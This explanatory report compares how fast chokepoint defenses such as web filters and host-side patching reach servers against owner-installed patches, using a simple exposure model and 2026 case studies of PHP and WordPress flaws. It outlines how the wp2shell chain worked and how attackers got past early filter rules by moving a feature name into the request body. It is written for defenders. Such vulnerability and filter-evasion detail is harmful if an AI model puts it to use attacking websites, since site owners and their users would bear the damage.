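# Chokepoint and endpoint defenses: how fast each can be deployed against AI-enabled threats

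## What the two kinds of defense are and how to compare their speed

A chokepoint defense protects many people when one or a few organizations act. For example, when a mail provider adds a rule to its spam filter, every account holder gets the protection the same day, usually without noticing. An endpoint defense protects a machine, building or body only when its owner acts. A smoke alarm, for instance, protects only the households that bought one, installed it and changed the battery. AI shortens the time an attacker needs, so it matters how long each kind of defense takes to arrive and how many people it eventually reaches.

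Most of the measurements come from computer security, so some of its terms need defining. An exploit is working code, or a method, that uses a software flaw to attack a system. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw. A web application firewall (WAF) is a filter in front of a website that blocks requests that look like attacks. A WAF does not remove the flaw, so an attacker can still exploit it by wording a request in a way the filter does not recognize or by finding a route around the filter.

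An organization under attack often relies on others to defend it. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) describes a target that gets its antivirus software from one company and its protection against floods of traffic from another. A keystone defender, such as a browser maker or a cloud company, is an outside organization whose software or network protects many others. Chokepoint and endpoint defenses also exist outside computing. A company that refuses a suspicious order for synthetic DNA is a chokepoint, and a vaccine is an endpoint defense.

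### From the unseen filter to the replaced device

Few real defenses are purely chokepoint or purely endpoint. A filter that the website's owner never sees comes closest to a pure chokepoint, but it works only if the owner has already put the site behind the filtering company's network. A new filtering rule doesn't protect other sites, however fast it is deployed. A forced update installs without the owner's approval, but the machine must be on. Other updates wait for the owner to approve them. The endpoint extreme is a device that the owner has to replace because its maker cannot or will not update it.

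*The Attack of the Clones* (Nappa, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) measured the middle of this scale by following ten popular Windows programs on 8.4 million computers over five years. Google's Chrome browser updated itself, and for a typical batch of flaws, half of the vulnerable computers had the patch within 15 days. Apple's QuickTime player prompted users to install new versions, and patching half of the vulnerable computers took 268 days. The data are old and the programs differ in more than how they update, but the gap is so wide that the prompt probably explains much of it.

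Chrome also took 246 days to patch 90% of vulnerable computers, even though it updates itself. Earlier research had found 97% of active copies up to date within 21 days. Nappa and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to inactive copies, which people had installed but rarely used. Attackers can still reach some of those copies, for instance with a file that opens in the program.

### The four steps of deployment delay

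Deployment delay is the time from knowing of a threat to having a defense in force. It has four steps:

1. Someone decides that the threat deserves a response.
2. Someone builds the fix, whether that is a patch, a filter rule or a vaccine.
3. Someone delivers the fix to the places that need it.
4. The owner acts: installs it, restarts the server, buys the new device, turns up for the injection.

A chokepoint removes or shortens only the delivery of a defense and the owner's part in deploying it. A browser maker with a billion users still has to believe the bug report and write a correct patch, and central control speeds up neither step. A filter rule may be quicker to write than a patch, but only because it is less work.

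For software, delivery and the owner's part usually take the most time. Nappa and colleagues studied 1,593 flaws and found that patching began within a week before or after public disclosure for 77% of them. For the median flaw, the patch took 45 days to reach half of the vulnerable computers. In other fields, development can take a larger share of the time, as when a new vaccine must be developed before it can be delivered.

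Owners have reasons to patch slowly. Microsoft says that a large organization works out what the flaw means for the business, finds the affected systems, checks what else depends on them, tests the fix, schedules its deployment and then watches for breakage. A factory may have software that it cannot take offline during production hours. Microsoft concludes that network controls should hold off attacks in the meantime. It sells such controls, which is a reason for some skepticism, but its example is fair. When a flaw in HTTP/2 (a protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages) lets attackers overload servers, the safest stopgap may be to switch HTTP/2 off, which slows the service for everyone. A network filter could instead cap the number of simultaneous streams that the attack relies on, without affecting ordinary visitors.

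### Why AI makes delay matter more

The time defenders have to respond to a newly published flaw has fallen from weeks in 2003 to days or hours. In 2003, Gerhard Eschelbeck of the security-scanning company Qualys found that 80% of exploits were available within 60 days of a flaw's publication, according to eWeek's *Black Hat*. More recently, the security company Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation starts within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). *Attackers weaponise public research within minutes* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports the security company CrowdStrike's findings on flaws with published proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates that an attack works. Attackers exploited 91% of these flaws within 48 hours, and in the fastest case 35 minutes after publication.

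These numbers describe the flaws that attackers care about, which are a small minority. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* puts the share of disclosed flaws that are confirmed, weaponized and remotely exploitable at under 1%. For those flaws, defenders may have no head start. Qualys cites an estimate from Google's threat intelligence group that the mean time to exploit was minus seven days in 2025, meaning that attacks began, on average, a week before the patch. Neither a filter nor a patch can target a flaw that no defender knows about, so a model of deployment delay has to measure from when defenders learn of the flaw and account for victims who were attacked before then.

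AI speeds up attackers in at least two ways, one of which is by turning patches into exploits. A patch shows where the flaw was, because anyone can compare the old code with the new. Nappa and colleagues described automatic methods for deriving exploits this way in 2015. In *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits*, Laurente-Ticong (November 2026) reported that Google had found an AI framework built to do this. Releasing a patch therefore also gives attackers a hint, and each day an owner then waits to install it is more useful to attackers than the day before the release.

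AI agents can also find exploits from very little information. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes an open-source developer whose AI agents found an exploit from a rough idea of the flaw, well before the public patch. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) reports that during the PHP2Shell attacks of October 2026, attempts reached Amazon's decoy servers 12 hours before the fix. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* reported in July 2026 that one attacker had a working exploit for a critical flaw nine hours after disclosure. The same month, Microsoft released fixes for more than 600 flaws, a record, so owners had more fixes to install and less time to install them.

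Meanwhile, owners had become slower to patch their systems. The telecommunications company Verizon publishes a yearly study of data breaches, and the 2026 edition covers how more than 13,000 organizations handled flaws in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's (CISA) list of flaws that attackers are known to use. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point* quotes the study's findings that the median time to patch one of these flaws fully rose from 32 days to 43, and that the share organizations fixed completely fell from 38% to 26%. According to Verizon's own summary (2026), attackers got in by exploiting flaws in 31% of breaches, more than with stolen passwords for the first time in 19 years.

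AI probably did not cause the slowdown. The study covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, and Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) points out that this was before the surge in AI-assisted bug-finding. Verizon attributes the slowdown to volume, since the median organization had 16 listed flaws to patch, up from 11. If five more flaws were enough to add 11 days, the months of 600 fixes are worrying.

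Speed also seems to be the main thing AI had changed for attackers up to early 2026. For the same study, Verizon and Anthropic examined 793 malicious users of Anthropic's Claude. *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (jcmunera, 2026) reports that the median technique these users asked about already had 55 known malware examples. That is fairly good news for filters, which work best against attacks that resemble earlier ones. However, Anthropic could only count the users it caught, and both the models and their users had changed by late 2026.

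### A simple model of protection over time

A chokepoint defense switches on, and an endpoint defense spreads. Two formulas capture the difference. For a chokepoint,

protected share = 0 before day d, and c × e from day d onward.

Here d is the deployment delay. Coverage, c, is the share of possible targets or attack routes that the defense reaches, and effectiveness, e, is the share of attacks it stops among those that pass through it. For an endpoint defense,

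protected share = m(1 − 2^(−t/h)).

Here t is the number of days since the fix became available, m is the share of owners who ever act, and h is the half-life of uptake, the time it takes for half of the remaining owners who will eventually act to do so. The protected share is m/2 after one half-life and 3m/4 after two. Qualys (2003) reported a half-life of 30 days for critical flaws, doubling with each step down in severity, and Qualys' *The Laws of Vulnerabilities 2.0* (2009) still found an average of about 30 days.

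In an example with invented numbers, a filter stops attacks on 20% of websites from day 0, while patching has a half-life of 30 days and every owner eventually patches. On day 1, the filter protects 20% of sites and patching protects 2.3%. Patching catches up shortly before day 10 and reaches 50% on day 30.

The defenses can be compared by adding up the unprotected share day by day, which gives the number of days the average site is exposed. Over 30 days, the filter alone leaves it exposed for 0.8 × 30 = 24 days. With patching alone, the total is the area under the curve 2^(−t/30), which is (30 / ln 2) × (1 − ½), or 21.6 days. With both, the total is 0.8 × 21.6 = 17.3 days, assuming owners patch at the same rate whether or not their sites are behind the filter.

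So the better defense depends on when the attacks come. Over the first week, the average site is exposed for 5.6 days with the filter and 6.5 with patching. The totals are equal at around day 20, and over 90 days the site is exposed for 72 days with the filter and 38 with patching. Attack timing also determines how much a delay matters. A filter that arrives on day 3 instead of day 0 adds only 0.6 of a day to the 30-day total, but it is useless against an attacker who hits every site within 48 hours.

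The assumption of independence is questionable, because sites behind a commercial filter may well belong to organizations with security staff, who also patch first. If the filtered 20% were the fastest 20% to patch, the two defenses together would leave 20.7 days of exposure, hardly better than patching alone. If they were the slowest 20%, the figure would be 15.6 days, because a filter helps most at sites that nobody maintains.

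Effectiveness is also a less reliable number than coverage. If a filter stops four attacks in five, an attacker who sends ten different versions, each with the same independent chance of getting through, has an 89% chance that at least one succeeds. Because AI makes many versions easy to produce, c × e is best read as the protection against a single attempt and as an upper limit on the protection against an attacker who keeps trying.

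### How owners patch in practice

Qualys supplied Verizon with patching records and published a longer analysis of them. In the latest year, to October 2025, it tracked 527 million cases, each a CISA-listed flaw on one machine, and counted how many were still open at intervals after the listing. The table compares these measurements with the formula, first using the illustrative numbers and then using numbers chosen to fit. In the fitted version, m is 91%, because 9% of cases were still open after a year, and h is 15.5 days, so that the curve passes through the measurement for day 28.

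| Days since listing | Still open, as Qualys measured | Formula, h = 30, m = 100% | Formula, h = 15.5, m = 91% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 68% | 85% | 76% |
| 28 | 35% | 52% | 35% |
| 91 | 21% | 12% | 11% |
| 364 | 9% | under 0.1% | 9% |

The formula predicts the general shape of the curve but is somewhat off at both ends, because owners act faster than it predicts at first and more slowly later. Between days 7 and 28, the number of open cases falls fast enough to halve every 22 days. Between days 182 and 364, the half-life is about 320 days. A mixture of fast and slow owners would produce this pattern, since the fast ones close their cases first and the slow ones remain. Nappa and colleagues found such a mixture in 2015, with security analysts taking 18 days to patch half of their vulnerable computers and ordinary users taking 45.

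By this measure, patching would overtake a filter covering 20% of sites within a week. But CISA lists a flaw only once it knows of attacks, so the measurement starts late, and owners had dealt with 12% of the cases before the listing. The records also come largely from organizations that pay for scanning. These are unlikely to include a small business with one forgotten server, so patching across the whole internet is presumably slower.

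The last 9% of cases mostly stay open. Between days 280 and 364, the open share fell by only 0.7 percentage points, leaving some 47 million cases open. Qualys attributes these to old systems, unclear ownership and machines that nobody dares to restart. They make up the unprotected remainder, the targets still exposed after a defense has spread as far as it will, and a shorter half-life would not protect them.

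Published medians for patching time differ widely. Verizon's is 43 days. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) uses the Qualys records and gives 9 days from detection to closure, while *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports 87 days from the credit-rating firm Moody's. Much of the gap between 9 and 43 days probably comes from how each source counts. Qualys counts each machine separately and takes its median only over the cases that were eventually closed. Verizon measures the time to patch a flaw fully, which one neglected laptop can delay for months. This difference also explains how organizations could close 91% of individual cases but completely fix only 26% of listed flaws.

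Abbasi argues from the steady 9-day median that defenders did not slow down, but that their workload outgrew their capacity. The median is weak evidence for this because it excludes cases that nobody closed, whose share rose from under 4% to 9% in a year. The share still open a week after a scanner first detected the flaw is better evidence. It barely changed, from 58% to 60%, and stayed between 58% and 64% over four years. Abbasi takes this as a limit on what human approval and scheduled maintenance can deliver, and recommends automated patching, which Qualys sells. The limit still looks real, at least for organizations that keep working the same way.

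Governments can try to speed up patching by ordering it. In June 2026 CISA ordered US federal civilian agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws within three days, as HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive* reports. The earlier deadlines were around two weeks. CISA gave attackers' use of AI as its reason for the change, according to the security company Automox. In the model, an agency that wants 90% of its machines patched in three days needs a half-life of about 22 hours. That leaves no time for approval meetings or monthly maintenance windows, so an agency that complies will have to let updates install themselves on most machines, which moves it some way toward the chokepoint end of the scale.

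The same questions apply to defenses as different as a filter rule, a replaced router and a vaccine. Who must act, and how many separate decisions does that involve? How long did the defense take, and which of the four steps took up most of that time? What did it cover when the attacks came, as opposed to a year later? What did it miss, either because it didn't cover the target or because the attack got through anyway? How much money did it cost, and what did it disrupt, such as legitimate traffic blocked by a filter or a service broken by a hurried patch?

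## PHP2Shell, October 2026: filters and large hosts first, millions of servers later

PHP is a programming language that web servers use to build pages. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) cites estimates that more than 70% of websites run on it. In October 2026, PHP's maintainers disclosed two critical flaws in the language itself, known together as PHP2Shell. Under some conditions, either flaw let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. One filtering company turned on a rule for all its customers, and the largest hosting companies received patches privately. Everyone else had to install a public update.

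The PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that pays several of PHP's developers, describes both flaws in *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). In the first, if a request reached the memory limit PHP sets for each request at exactly the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-built data in memory and later treat it as valid. In the second, after a fatal error at the wrong point, PHP could go on using memory that belonged to an earlier request. Nearly every request passes through the affected code. WordPress can install its own updates without waiting for the site's owner, but it runs on top of PHP, so updating WordPress could not remove the flaws.

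### Two years to a decision, ten weeks to a fix

The security firm Calif's *php2shell* (2026) traces the memory problem back to 2004, when the researcher Stefan Esser found the first flaw of this type that attackers could use over a network. In 2020 someone reported a seemingly harmless memory failure, and little came of it. After an outside audit in 2024, a PHP developer saw signs that attackers might be able to exploit the problem, but nobody found a way.

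The security team drafted several fixes, but each had a drawback. Some broke existing software, some gave attackers a new way to overload a server, and some required changes to many third-party extensions. The team worked by consensus and could not agree, so work stalled and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation calls the delay a structural failure. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) describes it as old technological debt coming due with interest. That is fair, although in 2024 the team was weighing certain breakage against an attack nobody had shown to work.

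Calif, which showed that PHP2Shell worked, began auditing PHP on July 30, 2026, under Patch the Planet, an OpenAI program that gives open-source projects access to restricted security models. Calif dates its discovery of the flaw to August 1 and spent the following days looking for better variants. It reported the flaw on August 11. OpenAI reported the same root cause that day, and the cloud security company Wiz sent a report on August 24.

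OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* credits the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model with helping Calif find the flaw. Calif also gives a good deal of credit to human knowledge. Its researchers had not expected to find anything critical, because every lab had already audited PHP with AI. The PHP Foundation had also scanned PHP with Anthropic's Claude Mythos earlier in the year. Calif's researchers succeeded after asking questions based on Esser's earlier work. AI made the search easier, but finding the flaw with that summer's models seems to have required someone who knew where to look.

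Of the four steps of deployment delay, the decision took about two years, and building the patch and preparing its release took 71 days, from August 11 to October 21. A filtering company could not have helped much in 2024, because it had no known attack to filter.

### From the leak to the fix

The coordinators planned to publish on October 22. Around 15:00 UTC on October 20, the two flaws' catalog numbers began circulating online, and the PHP project moved its release a day earlier. Attackers could learn little about the flaws from the numbers alone, but they could tell that something important was coming.

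| Time (UTC) | Event | Relative to the fix |
|---|---|---|
| October 20, about 15:00 | The catalog numbers start circulating | 22 h 40 min before |
| October 21, about 01:40 | The first attempts reach Amazon's decoy servers | about 12 h before |
| October 21, 03:02 | Cloudflare's filter rules take effect | 10 h 38 min before |
| October 21, 13:40 | PHP releases the fixed versions | 0 |
| October 21, 13:56 | Cloudflare announces its rules | 16 min after |

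The times for the rules and the fix come from EconoTimes' *Cloudflare Enabled PHP Firewall Protections Before Oct. 21 Fixes* (2026) and from a joint statement by the European Union's cybersecurity agency, reported in EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026). The time of the first attempts is less exact because it is based on Ezra and Zhang's figure of 12 hours before the fix. The Hacker News puts the release at around 14:00, the scheduled time. Cloudflare (2026), which runs a large network that websites use for speed and protection, confirms the order of events in its announcement, describing the rules as already in force before public disclosure.

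The filter therefore arrived more than ten hours before the patch, but 12 hours after the leak and probably more than an hour after the first attempts. EconoTimes reports that Cloudflare activated the rules after seeing traffic aimed at the flaws. According to OpenAI, Cloudflare and others had been helping to prepare protections in advance. One plausible reason for not activating the rules weeks earlier is that anyone with a site behind the filter could have sent it many requests and seen which ones it blocked, which would have narrowed the search for the flaws much as a published patch does. That risk mattered less once attackers were already using the flaws.

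The patch also depended on very few people. Daniel Scherzer, a developer who had joined the Foundation in September, pushed the final code at 6:30 in the morning after four hours' sleep, according to PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026). Most server owners install a ready-made package instead of compiling PHP from source, and a volunteer, Ondřej Surý, had to prepare packages on the new, earlier schedule. Even an endpoint defense can have a bottleneck in its delivery, in this case largely a single volunteer.

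### How one rule protects every customer

A site that uses Cloudflare's filter gives out Cloudflare's network address instead of its own, so a visitor's request goes first to one of Cloudflare's machines. The machine blocks the request if it matches a rule for a known attack, and otherwise forwards it to the site's own server. The reply travels back the same way.

To deploy a new rule, the company changes that list. Its engineers write the rule once and copy it to the company's machines around the world. The site's owner doesn't have to install or restart anything, or switch the rule on if it is a default. This removes the last of the four steps and makes delivery a routine operation inside one company.

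Free customers get the rule because their traffic passes through the same machines. Cloudflare had handled an earlier pair of WordPress flaws the same way. The WordPress security team told the company about them before publication, and Molteni, Choi and colleagues report in *Cloudflare WAF protects WordPress applications from two high-severity vulnerabilities* that the rules covered customers on free and paid plans, as long as their traffic went through the filter. A customer's site is still exposed if an attacker learns the server's own address and the server accepts direct connections.

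The PHP rules examined replies as well as requests. In tests, researchers had used the flaws to make servers reveal data from PHP's memory, including passwords and access keys. A filter that checks both can block a reply containing such data even if it did not recognize the attack in the request. Cloudflare (2026) introduced this matching of requests with replies for every customer on the day of the disclosure. It should make the filter harder to evade by rewording an attack, although an attacker who only wants to run a command may not need a reply that reveals data.

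On October 27, Cloudflare launched a public contest, tied to its bug bounty program, in which researchers tried to get past the filter and retrieve a hidden piece of text (Cloudflare, 2026). The contest tests how well the filter's rules work, which Cloudflare's traffic counts can't measure because a filter doesn't count the attacks it fails to recognize. It gives people who find a gap a reason to report it, but it can't prove that no gaps remain. It also opened six days after customers had started relying on the rules.

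### Patching the largest hosts in private

Many website owners rent space from a hosting company, which installs and runs PHP for thousands of customers on shared servers. The host is a keystone defender for those customers, and its patch works as a chokepoint defense because every site on a server gets the fix when the host updates it.

The coordinators used this. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) describes a months-long effort to get patches to the hosts with the most server space before the public release. The effort stayed mostly secret, despite the leak at the end.

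Private patching can be added to the formula for endpoint defenses. If hosts have already patched a share p of servers when the public patch comes out, then

protected share = p + (1 − p) × m(1 − 2^(−t/h)).

The coordinators did not publish p, so the table below uses an invented value of 30%. For the other servers, it uses the values that fitted the Qualys records (m = 91%, h = 15.5 days), which are probably too optimistic for the average PHP server.

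| Days after release | Public patch only | 30% patched in private |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 30% |
| 2 | 8% | 35% |
| 7 | 24% | 47% |
| 28 | 65% | 75% |
| 364 | 91% | 94% |

Without the private round, ordinary patching would take about nine days to protect 30% of servers. The private round helps most in the first 48 hours, when attackers exploit most flaws that have a published demonstration, and its benefit almost disappears over a year. The table also overstates the later benefit, since large hosts would probably have patched quickly anyway.

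Private patching has drawbacks, because every host told about the flaw could leak it and the hosts left out have to wait. A small hosting company may have been running the same PHP as its large competitor but learned of the flaw only when attackers did. OpenAI drew up a five-stage disclosure plan based on the PHP experience. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the plan lets the software's maintainers decide who learns first. That at least gives the choice to people who know where their software runs, though they may have little time to make it.

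### Attacks and break-ins

Tweakers' *Cloudflare ziet 'miljoenen' PHP2Shell-misbruikpogingen sinds bekendmaking* reports that Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said the company had seen millions of attempts to exploit the flaws. Some came in the hours before disclosure, and the number grew afterwards.

An attempt is a request that matches a rule, whether or not it leads to a break-in. One scanner can produce a huge number of attempts by sending the same request to every site it finds, and some requests may come from researchers or from owners checking their own servers. Even so, a small failure rate matters at this volume. If a filter misses one attempt in a thousand, a thousand out of a million get through, and the sites they reach then depend on whether someone has patched the server.

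The early attempts on Amazon's decoy servers are more worrying, because few people should have known how to attack the flaws at that point. Whittaker suggests that highly skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws independently. Independent discovery is quite plausible, because Calif, OpenAI and Wiz all reported the problem within two weeks of one another. The leak may also have given attackers enough to work from. The attempts began roughly ten and a half hours after the catalog numbers appeared, and Schneier's example of AI agents building an exploit from a rough idea suggests that a hint can help attackers a great deal.

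When PHP released the fixes, its security team said it had not seen a working exploit used outside testing. This is consistent with Amazon's observation, since the attempts on the decoys may have failed or the team may not yet have heard of them.

Reports of successful attacks followed within about a week. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported on October 28 that attackers linked to China had hit targets in four countries and compromised 24 firewalls, which led to a breach of a network linked to the US government. A firewall controls traffic into and out of a network and usually has a web page for its administrators. If the attackers came in through such a page, neither central defense would have helped. Owners seldom put that page behind a commercial web filter, and no hosting company patches the firewall for them. The owners must wait for the manufacturer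 to release an update and then install it themselves.

### The servers left to their owners

The PHP project fixed versions 8.2, 8.3, 8.4 and 8.5. Versions 8.1 and older no longer get standard updates, so anyone running them has to find a fix from another supplier, adapt the official one or move to a newer version. Moving can be hard because newer versions drop features that old websites use, and the person who wrote the site may no longer be around.

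ZoomEye, a search engine for internet-connected machines, counted about 2.65 million hosts running PHP 7.4, which stopped receiving official updates in 2022. That count is not a reliable measure of how many servers remain unprotected.

The true figure could be much lower because of back-porting. The companies and volunteers who distribute Linux, the operating system on most web servers, promise their users that software won't change unexpectedly. So when a flaw appears, they add only the lines that fix it to the old version. The server is then safe, but it may still report its version as PHP 7.4, and a scanner that relies on the reported version counts it as vulnerable.

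Version counts can also undercount vulnerable servers, because many owners hide the PHP version whether or not they have patched. A version number also doesn't show how easy a server is to attack. The PHP Foundation says the first flaw was most dangerous on servers that run PHP inside the Apache web server, where researchers broke in with default settings before any of the site's own code ran. On PHP-FPM, the other common arrangement, the attack had to go through the site's code. A server that reports an old version may also be behind a filter.

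A scanner could find out whether a server is patched by trying the attack, but doing this to other people's servers risks crashing them and is illegal in many countries. The owner can look up which fixes the installed package contains. So the best information about endpoint coverage is spread among millions of owners, while Cloudflare can tell from its own records which sites have its rule. A falling count of old versions over several weeks is still useful evidence that owners are acting, though the count at any one time is much harder to interpret than the trend.

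Two days after the October release, another critical PHP flaw became public, in the code that tracks file uploads. Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* that the fix was due only on November 19, so even diligent owners had no official patch to install for 27 days. That day PHP fixed seven critical flaws, one of which remained because the October repair of PHP2Shell was incomplete, according to Arghire (2026) in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*. Everyone who had patched in October had to patch again, whereas a filtering company can revise an incomplete rule itself. On November 20, Cloudflare (2026) described filter protection against phpAfterShell, a flaw in the way PHP stores visitors' sessions.

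### Switching the site off

Some owners protected their servers by disconnecting them. Krazit reports that many sites went offline before the patches came out. Popular AI (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, lists government agencies and media organizations among those that responded, and PHP Architect describes governments across Europe taking servers offline. Popular AI stresses that the outages were precautions, not evidence that anyone had hacked the sites.

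Taking a site offline is an endpoint defense that works within minutes and needs no patch. Nobody can attack the site over the web while it is down, but this protects only that one site, and users lose the entire service. It made most sense between the leak and the release, when owners whose sites weren't behind a filter had nothing to install. Losing a town's news page for an afternoon does little harm, but losing an online benefits office for that long might do a lot.

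Some of these owners may have gained little from the shutdown, because their host had already patched or their traffic already went through a filter. They may not have known they were already protected, because these defenses were kept secret to prevent attackers from learning about the flaws.

### Why the damage stayed small

By October 30, the wave of mass break-ins that Whittaker and others had expected had not happened. In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted.

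Whittaker's explanation for the quiet is that early protection of the largest hosts kept many servers safe, and that the flaws were so difficult to exploit that most attackers could not build a working attack in time. Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, the BSI, also said the flaws were harder to exploit than expected.

If patched hosts and filters were the main reason there were no mass break-ins, attackers should have broken into large numbers of servers without early protection, such as those that small businesses run themselves. Whittaker says that millions of websites and servers were still unpatched at the end of October, yet the mass break-ins did not happen there either. Early protection can't directly explain why these servers survived. It may have helped them a little by removing the largest targets and so making an attack less profitable, but that effect seems too weak to account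 for most of their survival. Difficulty probably explains more of what happened in the first ten days.

Some evidence points the other way. Calif says it eventually built reliable exploits for both common ways of running PHP, and researchers reproduced the attack on servers set up for WordPress, Drupal and Joomla, three popular systems for building websites. So the hard part seems to be mostly building the exploit. Once someone shares a reliable version, less skilled attackers can use it, and AI makes it easier to build one from scratch. The difficulty gave owners time to patch, but only by luck, since no defender chose how hard the flaws would be to exploit.

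Some attacks may also have gone undetected, because skilled groups often prefer to stay hidden and a break-in can take months to discover. The breach that Corvin reported targeted particular networks, as one would expect if only a few capable attackers had the exploit early on.

The October response was still reasonable. On October 20, nobody outside a small group could know how hard the exploit would be to build, and the central measures caused little disruption compared with widespread break-ins across the web. The shutdowns are more debatable, because each one was certain to disrupt service and some of the servers were already safe.

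### ruby2shell

The response to ruby2shell a month later, in November 2026, was the same. Ruby2shell let attackers who had not logged in corrupt memory in default applications built with Rails and Sinatra, popular toolkits for making websites in the programming language Ruby. On November 20, 24 minutes after its phpAfterShell post, Cloudflare (2026) announced that its filter blocked the attack for all customers, including those on free plans.

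Far fewer websites use Ruby than PHP, so the stakes were lower. The filtering company did much the same work as before, writing a rule and sending it through a system that already reaches every customer. Ruby site owners had to start from the beginning, with a different package to update and different code to test. Websites outside the filtering network in October were still outside it in November unless their owners had moved them, so the same sites go without the fast defense each time.

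## Automatic updates: WordPress, browsers and operating systems

Nobody could push the PHP2Shell fix to every server, so owners outside the large hosting companies had to install it themselves. WordPress, Firefox and Windows can all download a patch without the owner's help, which moves most of the delivery and some of the owner's work to the publisher. How much work remains for the owner varies widely between programs.

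### How an automatic update travels

A developer writes the fix and others review it. The publisher builds, tests and releases the new version, often to a small share of users first. If nothing breaks, the publisher widens the release until every copy can download it. The device downloads the update, usually in the background, and applies it when the program or device restarts.

The publisher controls everything up to the download. After that, the device has to be on and connected, with updates enabled, and most programs don't run the new code until someone restarts them or the device. A browser left open for three weeks can run the old code that whole time, even if the new version is already on the disk.

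A staged rollout, which releases an update to a few users first, limits the harm from a bad update, such as the one from CrowdStrike that crashed millions of Windows computers in 2024. However, most users wait longer for the protection. If a publisher offers an update to 1% of users on the first day, 10% by the second, 50% by the third and everyone by the fourth, the average user waits 0.99 + 0.9 + 0.5 = 2.39 days longer than with an immediate release.

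Whether the wait is worth it depends on q, the chance that an update is faulty and breaks the machines that install it, and a, the daily chance that an attacker breaks into an unpatched machine. If the two harms are equally bad and faults always show up on the first day, an immediate release exposes the average user to a risk of q and a staged one to a risk of 0.01q + 2.39a. Staging is therefore better as long as a is below about 0.41q. If one update in 1,000 is faulty, the daily risk of a break-in has to be below about 1 in 2,400 for staging to be better. It is probably that low for most flaws, since attackers use so few of them, but it may not be for a flaw that attackers exploit within hours.

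WordPress recently added a delay of this kind for plugins, the add-ons that site owners install. *Protect The Shire* (2026) announced in June that each new plugin version would wait up to 24 hours before sites install it automatically, so that people and an AI reviewer can check it. Without a check, someone could buy or hijack a popular plugin and send malicious code to every site that uses it, which had already happened on a small scale. The delay makes that harder, but it also gives attackers up to a day to study a security fix before sites install it. *Protect The Shire* predicts that the wait could eventually shrink to minutes.

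### wp2shell, July 17, 2026

The core WordPress software, not counting plugins, runs about a third of the web. On July 17, 2026, the WordPress security team released fixes for two flaws, together known as wp2shell, that let an attacker take over an ordinary site without logging in.

The first flaw was in a feature that lets programs bundle several requests into one. *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026), from UT Austin RSOC, a security center for public institutions in Texas, explains the flaw. WordPress checked the bundled requests in one pass and ran them in another, tracking them in two parallel lists. A malformed address put the lists out of step, so one request ran under another's permission check. This let the attacker reach the second flaw, an SQL injection, in which text from a visitor ends up inside a command to the site's database. From there the attacker could create an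 administrator account, log in and upload a plugin containing any code they liked.

Adam Kues of the security company Searchlight Cyber found the chain using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. Searchlight Cyber's *wp2shell* (2026) reports that this took about $25 of computing and roughly ten hours, though Kues chose where to look, steered the model and checked its results.

WordPress had warned hosting companies as well as Cloudflare, whose rules went live at 17:03 UTC, according to Molteni and colleagues. Wordfence, which sells a WordPress security plugin, dates the first probing in its records to 23:29 UTC that evening and the first clear injection attempt to 13 minutes later (*wp2shell Aftermath*, 2026). Patchstack, which also sells WordPress protection, saw attacks on its customers sooner, about an hour and a half after the release (Jong, *Ninety minutes*, 2026). The corrected code had appeared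 in WordPress's public development repository an hour and a half before the release, so these attacks came about three hours after the fix became public.

A public exploit was published on July 18, and mass attacks began the same day. Kues had withheld the technical details to give owners the weekend to update, but other researchers worked them out from the patch.

Jong says that nearly every filter rule from the first hours, including Patchstack's own, had the same gap. The rules looked for the name of the bundling feature in the web address, because every published exploit put it there. WordPress also accepts the name in the body of the request, so an attacker could move it there and get past the filter. Patchstack warned other companies before publishing the finding, but from about 17:00 UTC on July 21 it saw attackers using this method. A site that relied on one of these rules therefore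 had about four days before it needed a better rule or the patch.

Some companies also protected paying customers first. Wordfence gave its rule to paying customers on July 17 and scheduled it for free users 30 days later, on August 16. Searchlight Cyber's customers received a warning and mitigations two days before the patch existed. Cloudflare, however, gave its rules to free customers immediately. A central defense can reach everyone on the same day, but the company running it may prefer to sell early access.

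### How many sites had updated

WordPress forced the update on sites running affected versions wherever it could, and some hosts installed it themselves. WordPress VIP (2026), which runs WordPress for large customers, told those customers that it had already updated every affected site and that they didn't need to do anything.

Measuring the result across the web is harder. Wiz's *Exploitation in the Wild of wp2shell* (2026) counted organizations before and after the first 24 hours. Censys (2026), which scans the internet, counted sites on July 20. Canadian Web Hosting (2026) searched the disks of its shared servers and reported results as of August 7.

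| Time after release | What the company counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | Organizations using WordPress with at least one vulnerable copy (Wiz) | 50%, down from 60% |
| 1 day | Organizations using WordPress with a vulnerable copy open to the internet (Wiz) | 10%, down from 25% |
| 3 days | Sites that show their version number (Censys) | 54% in the affected range |
| 3 weeks | Copies of WordPress on one host's shared servers (Canadian Web Hosting) | About 5% had needed patching |

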